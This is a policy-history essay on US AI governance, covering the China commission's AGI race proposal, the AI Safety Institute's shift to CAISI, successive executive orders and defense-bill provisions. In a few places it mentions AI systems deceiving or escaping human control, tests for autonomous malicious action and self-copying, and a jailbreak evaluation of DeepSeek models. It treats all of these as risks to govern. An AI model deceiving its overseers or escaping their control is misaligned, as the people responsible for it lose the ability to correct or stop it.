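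The AI commission had 44 staff and studied only AI. The China commission had 19 staff in 2024, none with a job title that mentions technology. Its report that year discussed AI and three other technologies in a single chapter, and also covered China's economy, consumer goods, the Middle East, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Congress had asked the AI commission to look into ethics and the risks of military AI, but the China commission's subject is a rival country, so it is likely to treat AI as another area of rivalry.

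The China commission has been more open than the AI commission was at first. It has had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act since 2005, the law that EPIC had to go to court to enforce against the AI commission. In 2024 it heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings and published the transcripts.

### What the commissioners asked for

The 2024 report has 32 recommendations. The commissioners singled out ten as the most important and put AGI first. They wrote that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members approved the report.

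The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to provide the money. It also wanted the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority ratings the government can attach to orders it considers important to national defense, and a supplier has to fill a DX order ahead of its other work. If a factory had orders for electrical transformers from a hospital, an Army base and a data center training an AGI system, a DX rating would get the data center its transformers first, even if the hospital had ordered a year earlier.

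The commissioners did not name a sum, a deadline or an agency to run the program, and Reuters noted that they gave no specific investment strategy (Martina and Tong, 2024). Unlike the AI commission, they supplied no table of costs or draft legal text, so a senator who supported the AGI proposal would have had to design the program.

The goal was also unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain, and added in the same sentence that these would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that does office work as well as an average accountant might meet a loose reading of the first half, while the second half describes what people usually call superintelligence, a system that outdoes every mathematician, surgeon and general. A government paying companies to build AGI needs to know which of the two it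 is paying for.

The commissioners attached no safety conditions to the recommendation, such as alignment research, tests before each larger training run, protection against theft or a plan for controlling the finished system. They did not object to safety rules in general, since the same list recommends letting the Consumer Product Safety Commission force recalls of hazardous Chinese goods when the seller does not respond.

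The commissioners were also suspicious of talks with China. They wrote that Beijing used "the promise of bilateral dialogues on narrow areas of common interest" to derail American competition policy. The report came out on November 19, three days after Biden and Xi reached their agreement in Lima on nuclear decisions. The commissioners had finished their text in October, before that agreement, but it was the kind of narrow result they doubted was worth much.

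### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. If he was right, the case for an American program would be much stronger, because the United States could not prevent a race by holding back.

The USCC's evidence for its AGI proposal should be in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter contains good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI and was spending heavily. State-led investment in the Chinese chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a further fund had raised $47.5 billion. The chapter also notes that China had run national technology drives before, including the one that produced its atomic bomb in 1964. So China's government could probably mount a crash program if it wanted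 to.

Other evidence in the chapter suggests that China was not racing to build AGI. The commissioners described China's results across the main parts of AI as "mixed" and put the United States ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power. They cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. They described China's main current program as an effort to bring digital technology into the rest of the economy.

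The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He complained that Helberg had made a very serious allegation that the commission's report did not support, and that Reuters had printed it unchallenged. He did not claim that China was staying out of the race. Lovely compared the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, when the Americans had dozens.

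The comparison is a fair warning about how such claims spread. It is less useful for settling the facts, because satellites can photograph missile sites but can't show what a government plans for its AI companies.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI program, later told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they thought. This is an argument for acting without evidence of a race, which suggests that he did not have much. The commissioners might still have had secret evidence, since they received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex.

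Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commissioners wrote that OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3" had surprised China's AI industry in late 2022, but no product had that name. They also called OpenAI a closed model, though it is a company. These mistakes don't bear on what China was doing or whether AGI would matter enormously, but they do suggest that nobody who knew the field well had checked the draft, which is worrying when the first recommendation is about AI.

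### Helberg and Palantir

Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to the military. The commission wanted contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others", so Palantir could well have gained from the program. Helberg also co-chaired, with Michael Wessel, a February 2024 hearing that the technology chapter drew on. USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) records the hearing.

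Helberg's tie to Palantir is still a poor explanation for the recommendation, because the idea was Kuiken's and eleven other commissioners voted for the report. It is a better reason to discount his statement about China, which he made without evidence and which supported spending in his own industry. Reuters did mention the tie in the story that quoted him.

### The commissioners' answers on safety

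Axios interviewed Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair at the time, in February 2025. Kuiken said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

Axios asked how the commissioners had weighed the risk of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government have AGI than the Chinese government. "There are definitely risks along the way," he said, and the country would have to confront them. Schriver was not troubled by Washington's retreat from regulation, because he thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules. He said he would worry more if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged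 ahead.

Kuiken's answer covers the real danger of misuse by a hostile government but not loss of control, since a system that its makers cannot control is dangerous whichever country they live in. The Manhattan Project is a misleading model here. An atomic bomb can go off by accident, but it cannot pursue a goal its designers did not intend, so they never had to solve that problem.

A government program could have helped with safety, because a government that pays for a system can insist on seeing the test results, set security rules against theft and stop the work if something goes wrong. The commission asked for none of these conditions. A single national project might also relieve American companies of the pressure to beat each other, but the commission proposed contracts with several companies, which would probably have left that pressure in place. It could easily have improved the recommendation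 by adding a sentence, such as one reserving a tenth of the money for alignment research.

The crash program might also have started the race it was meant to win, because it would have given China's leaders a strong reason to pursue AGI if they had not already decided to. Eric Schmidt opposed such a program in his March 2025 paper with Hendrycks and Wang. The proposal therefore divided people who agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China.

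### What China's AI+ plan is for

The program the commissioners described in their technology chapter is called AI+, or "AI Plus". Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, in his yearly report to China's legislature. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that AI Plus is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. He said flatly that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

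By his account, their priorities are cheaper and more efficient models, wide adoption, and machines that work in the physical world. A factory owner following this strategy could use a free model that spots faulty welds or a robot that carries parts, and would not need a system that can outthink a physicist. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Spending plans are consistent with this picture. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan thought the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition were only about computing power and a race to AGI. He did identify one Chinese effort that resembles the Manhattan Project, the country's drive to make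 its own advanced chips, which he said American export controls had made more urgent.

The China commission has since moved toward a similar view. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper by its staff, describes how Chinese developers give away capable models, which factories and logistics firms can use cheaply. The resulting real-world data helps China's manufacturers improve further. In a press release, the commission said the two countries have "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". This is hard to reconcile with Helberg's claim, though the paper still describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades.

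Chinese companies can build things their government isn't aiming for. Chan noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of achieving AGI, and a model that gets better at running a factory may also get better at many other tasks. The government could also change its mind quickly. His testimony is therefore strong evidence that Beijing was not racing to build AGI, but weaker evidence that no Chinese company will build it.

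Chan drew a conclusion about safety that the commission had not. Someone planning a cyberattack could split the work between an American model and a Chinese one, so that neither company saw enough to be suspicious. He suggested that the two countries consider common safety protocols and a way to warn each other about such patterns, while continuing to compete.

### What became of the proposal

When Axios spoke to the commissioners, Congress was busy with a budget package, and specific legislation on AGI was left for later. The commissioners planned to keep promoting the report to lawmakers and officials.

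In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program, with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The China commission had made the same comparison, but for a program to acquire AGI. The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific research by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. A physicist might use it to test thousands of designs for a fusion reactor. The mission is closer to the AI commission's shared computing resource than to the program the China commission called for.

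Private spending had also made the proposed funding less necessary. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The four American companies in Chan's comparison planned to spend nearly twenty times the inflation-adjusted cost in one year. The DX rating might have helped them more than the funding, since Chan lists shortages of transformers and high-voltage equipment among the obstacles to new data centers. But the rating would have moved them ahead of everyone else who needed the same equipment.

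The commission did not publicly repeat the idea a year later. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not recommend an AGI program. Recommendation 8, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so the commissioners may have continued the discussion there.

The table compares the commission's AI proposals over three years. The 2026 row relies on a Chinese-language summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which covers only some of that year's 30 recommendations.

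| Report | Main AI proposals | AGI program | Measures against AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Contracts and a DX rating for AGI; possible ban on advanced Chinese humanoid robots | First recommendation | None in the AGI recommendation |
| 2025 | Tracking technology in advanced chips; renting chips to China instead of selling them; a task force on robots and autonomous systems | None in the public list | Talks with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons; cybersecurity standards to deal with Chinese-made autonomous systems |
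| 2026 | A national data initiative; proof that chip sales to China do not use up capacity Americans need | Not mentioned in the summary | Independent security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses |

The commission's 2025 proposal on renting chips would have let Chinese customers use the most powerful exportable chips only through the cloud. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access, which is not possible once a chip has been sold. The plan would also have required cloud companies to identify their customers and report suspected military use or espionage. These requirements are close to what advocates of compute governance want, although the commission was concerned about China, not dangerous models in general. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting chips was stricter because it required licenses.

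The clearest effort at restraint in the 2025 list is a request to the State Department for talks on autonomous weapons, but it is part of a larger program to build and deploy such systems faster. The commissioners also wanted a military drone factory that would put new designs into service within one to two years and improve them later, without waiting for "flawless specifications". The AI commission had at least argued that greater dependence on a system required stronger grounds for trusting it.

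### Attention turns to Chinese models

The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18, 2026, with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. The report has one chapter on how China turns data into economic and military assets and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models.

Kuiken's emphasis had changed by August 2026. When the commission published a study of China's data policy that month, he called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile account by a Chinese news site that drew on a Reuters report. The commissioners thought American companies had nearly exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from factories and vehicles that web crawlers could not reach. The month before, Kuiken had led the commission's first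 visit to China in seven years and complained of a cold reception. Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology quoted in the article, said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

The most important 2026 proposal for AI safety concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes the weights. As Radio Free Asia summarized it, companies would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization to use Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. Safety advocates have long wanted outside testing of powerful models. But the rule, as summarized, depends on where a model comes from, so it would not cover an American model with the same flaw as a Chinese one.

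Two days after the commission's report, the House committees on China and homeland security published a *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) that took a similar view. In its full title, they warned that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Over seven months, they had questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of this use was hard to trace.

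In their foreword, the chairmen compared the models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen also described a danger less related to dependence on China. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It was about as capable of this as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because Zhipu had published the weights, anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing could remove the safeguards.

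The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". A cheap American model would reduce dependence on China, and buyers would know who made it. But if it were as capable as Zhipu's model and its weights were public, a criminal could strip its safeguards in the same way.

Helberg had said in 2024 that China was racing to AGI, but the chairmen wrote that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used stolen American capabilities to close the gap.

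## The federal AI safety institute under Biden and Trump

By the time the China commission proposed its AGI program in 2024, the Commerce Department had a small office to test advanced models for dangers. The Biden administration had announced this office, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, two days after the president signed a broad executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration kept the institute but renamed it twice and gave it a different mission.

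### The October 2023 executive order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order gives three examples of what such a model might do: help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception.

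Until the commerce secretary chose a different threshold, the reporting rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the rule was aimed at models that companies had not yet built. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, though a real training run would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

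A company planning a training run above the threshold had to tell the government about its plans, its defenses against theft and who held the model's weights. Later it had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to report any tests it had run that covered biological weapons, hacking, influence operations or the model's ability to copy itself. These rules did not let the government block a release, whatever the results.

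Biden's order went well beyond the AI commission's idea of safety. The commission had proposed oversight only for government agencies, whereas the order placed duties on private companies and included evasion of human control in a legal definition. This was partly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the two years between the commission's closing and the order.

### The legal basis in security law

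A president needs legal authority to make private companies file reports, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. The act is also the source of the DX rating that the China commission later wanted for AI companies' suppliers. A separate rule would have made cloud companies report foreign customers training large models. Biden based that rule on emergency economic powers and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks.

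The Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors light regulation, argued that parts of the order exceeded the president's powers. It said earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act to address shortages of physical goods, while Biden was using it to regulate AI. The objection has some force, because AI models were not in short supply. However, the act also lets the government collect information from industry, which makes a reporting requirement easier to defend than a requirement to get permission would have been. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

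Much of the rest of the order needed no emergency law. Biden told NIST to write guidelines for safe development and red-team tests, and told the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The order also covered far more than dangerous models. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) warns of fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs as well as risks to national security. The broad scope attracted supporters with many different concerns, but also gave opponents more to dislike.

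### The institute and the 2024 memorandum

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute separately from the order, and the Commerce Department set it up within NIST. According to a NIST presentation (2024), the announcement came in November 2023, and a consortium of outside members was named the following February. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety. His appointment put a researcher from the field in a senior federal job, whereas the AI commission's fifteen members had included no full-time researcher in it.

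In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings that November and December.

Biden gave the institute a larger role on October 24, 2024, in a National Security Memorandum (NSM-25). The memorandum aimed for the United States to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, use AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and build an international framework for governing the technology. Safety was part of all three aims, and competition with other countries motivated much of the rest. Ben Buchanan, one of the former CSET staff linked to the chip controls, was by then Biden's special adviser on AI.

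Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary tests of safety, security and trustworthiness. It had 180 days to seek early access to at least two frontier models (the most capable models companies are building). It would test whether the models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was responsible for classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department was responsible for testing nuclear and radiological risks.

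All of this testing was justified on security grounds, even where safety researchers had raised the danger for years. When he presented the memorandum, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also gave a competitive reason. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, so officials who doubted that AI was safe would be slower to use it. The AI commission had made the same argument about military systems in 2021. The institute was now applying it to private companies' models, and some of those companies had agreed to take part.

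### Revocation and the Paris speech

Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting duties. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make those duties permanent but never finished it. Three days after the rescission, Trump signed his own AI order, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's.

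On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The future of AI, he said, would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories. He wanted American AI to remain the world standard, free of heavy regulation and ideological bias, and to create jobs.

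Much of Vance's case against safety rules had little to do with China, though he did speak of competition and warned other governments against technology deals with authoritarian regimes. He criticized European regulation and suspected that large companies asked for safety rules because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. That suspicion is reasonable for some rules, but it is a poor objection to a duty that applied only above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold a small company could not have afforded to reach.

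### The old and new missions

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the safety institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an odd description of the institute, because its guidance and testing agreements were voluntary.

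The table compares the six tasks in Lutnick's announcement with the institute's earlier goals, which come from NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024) and the October 2024 memorandum.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding idea | Beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI secure |
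| Research | Advance the science of AI safety | Develop ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems |
| Good practice | Develop and spread the practices of AI safety | Help industry write voluntary standards |
| Role with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Dangers to test for | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, malicious action by a model on its own, automated AI development | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
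| Foreign models | Not among the three goals | Assess rivals' models, look for hidden backdoors and track the state of international competition |
| Work abroad | Build a global network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and secure American dominance of standards |

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the more hopeful view of Americans for Responsible Innovation that the core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao's description fits the research and international work, but the advocacy group was right about the testing, such as checking whether a chatbot could help someone make nerve gas, which changed little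 between May and July 2025.

The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the missing word "safety". It makes sense for a small office to test for dangers it can measure. But nobody can fully demonstrate a loss of control until a system is capable of one, and by then a warning may come too late to help much. The new list begins with "such as", so CAISI could still study loss of control if its leaders wanted to.

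### The AI Action Plan and the work that survived

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, under the title *Winning the Race*. It presents AI as a race for global dominance and contains more than 90 proposals, mostly to speed up research, construction and exports. Yet the plan also includes a fair amount of safety work. Several parts of the earlier program continued under the plan, the new center or both:

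- **Evaluation of frontier models.** The plan told CAISI to test for national-security risks together with the companies that build the models, and to examine Chinese models for weaknesses.
- **Interpretability and control.** DARPA was to start a research program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on understanding models, controlling them and making them harder to attack.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, which builds on a measure in Biden's order.
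- **Protection against theft.** Agencies were to help AI companies defend their models and data centers against spies and other attackers.
- **Shared expertise.** CAISI kept the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that the safety institute had set up in 2024 to test models for security risks.

The paper argued for funding interpretability because people understand the inner workings of advanced models poorly, which makes the models hard to rely on in defense, where lives are at stake. The AI commissioners would have found this reasoning familiar.

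CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how the competitive mission could produce safety findings. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. That information is useful to buyers in any country, but if CAISI publishes mainly the failures of foreign models, the public will learn less about the American models that most Americans use.

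### Testing agreements and staff in 2026

CAISI's testing grew during the first half of 2026. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities.

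In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the office and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Other staff have also left, and the office's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

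CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In July, NIST had opened another program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The program could help buyers compare models, but it does not replace published findings on dangerous ones.

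The center has little basis in law. It began as an executive project, and its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies. Some members of Congress have proposed establishing it permanently in law. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can rename or redirect it with a press release, as Lutnick did.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after dropping a stricter draft in May. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, directs agencies to strengthen their computer defenses and design a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release. The table compares the order with Biden's reporting rule.

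| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Commerce chose another threshold | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| What companies do | Must report plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Agencies in charge | Commerce, with NIST writing guidance on tests | Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency; Commerce is consulted |
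| Main dangers | Weapons, hacking, influence operations, loss of control | Hacking |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing |

A threshold based on ability has advantages over one based on computing power. Biden's initial threshold would have missed an efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that turned out to be highly skilled at hacking, but Trump's could catch it. However, Trump's could miss a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that was brilliant at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking, which Biden's would have caught. Access to a model is also more useful than a report on it, because testers can check the company's claims. The weakness of the 2026 system is that a company can decline to take part.

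The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, including alignment, to security. This is a fair account of the priorities, but the categories overlap. Checking whether a criminal could use a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, is also safety work by any ordinary definition. The shift has reduced attention to models that act against their developers' wishes.

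The new order also moved authority from the standards agency to the intelligence community. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and the May draft did not list the commerce secretary among those to consult. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposed that federally funded research centers check the assessments. The good reasons for keeping the details of a hacking test secret do not explain why the public cannot have a general definition of the models the test covers.

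The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not released them by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The Trump administration has used compulsion at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Biden's order gave officials no such power, so on this narrow point Trump went further than Biden in restraining a company.

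### The memorandum's replacement

NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Trump revoked the 2023 order, until he replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

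The new memorandum still requires AI systems used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". EPIC complained that officials had received little guidance on how to protect privacy and civil liberties, which NSM-25 had emphasized. The memorandum also requires companies to get approval before they disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. Commanders have an interest in not losing a system during a battle, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to fix it.

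### The move toward the White House

In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk were among those at the meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The companies' voluntary safety pact came on September 29. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance again favored working with companies over regulating them. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

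On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term, "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

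The administration also planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften or bury findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought the center might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Without published reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

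### The race argument and the change of president

The change of president caused most of the break in policy in January 2025. Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". That passage does not mention China. DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors and officials, on the day Trump revoked the order, so the alarm cannot have caused the revocation. Biden's advisers also believed the United States was in a race with China, and had used that belief to justify testing. If Harris had won the 2024 election, the order would probably have survived despite the same rivalry with China.

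The race argument had more influence on what replaced the old policy. It explains why CAISI studies Chinese models and the state of international competition, and why its work abroad shifted from building a network of safety institutes to resisting foreign rules. Trump also used the argument against regulation at home. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), his December order meant to discourage state AI laws, begins with American leadership and "dominance across many domains".

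Under Trump, the institute mostly ended its work on discrimination and misinformation, which divided the parties, but continued testing for hacking and biological weapons, which officials of either party could defend as national security. It also continued research on interpretability and control, although testing under Biden had addressed the danger of losing control more clearly. In this case, the security framing seems to have protected some safety work from a president who disliked the rest of the program.

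The weakened 2026 order is the most likely example of officials cutting back a safety measure because of the race with China. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14. Defense One reports that the White House dropped the draft after companies complained of overregulation. Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous website citing the Council on Foreign Relations, reports instead that the draft was dropped because it might make the United States less competitive with China. That is a weak source for an important claim. The two reasons are also hard to separate, because companies that want a shorter review have an incentive to mention China.

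Both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press, although some officials had compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Competition may therefore have deprived the government of up to 60 days of voluntary access. The administration had come to office promising to remove restrictions on AI, but by the summer of 2026 it wanted to examine new models before their release. The AI race had continued in the meantime, but models had also become much better at hacking.

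## AI safety in recent defense bills and the proposals for a new commission

Presidents created, renamed and redirected the federal safety institute without legislation. Congress did most of its lawmaking on AI through the yearly defense bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The 1,259-page fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen AI provisions, including one that orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI.

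### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the other members are mostly deputies from the military services, under secretaries whose work bears on AI, and officials directly responsible for it, such as the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The AI commission had proposed a similar committee, which Congress permitted but did not require.

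The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Its report has to include:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and for reducing the risks
- a forecast of advanced models and of technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and new kinds of chips
- an analysis of what putting such systems into military networks would mean for operations, training, doctrine and budgets
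- a strategy for oversight, with ethical, policy and technical guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse
- an assessment of where rival countries' AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI
- an analysis of the threats from advanced AI, with options for countering them

A year earlier, the China commission had asked Congress to fund a race to AGI and attached no safety conditions. Section 1535 instead orders planning and includes risk and human oversight among the committee's main duties, though much of the list of duties still concerns rivals.

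The act's wording gives the committee broad discretion. It does not define AGI, so skeptical chairs could decide that no system will qualify for many years. An earlier version described AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". "Appropriate" human decision-making is also a loose standard, as it is in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues list no duty that specifically mentions a system escaping its operators' control, though a policy on risk could cover that.

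The Pentagon had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, but as of June 30 no public document showed that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law does not require the department to announce either step. If the committee started on time and met only as often as required, once every three months, it would meet three or four times before its report was due.

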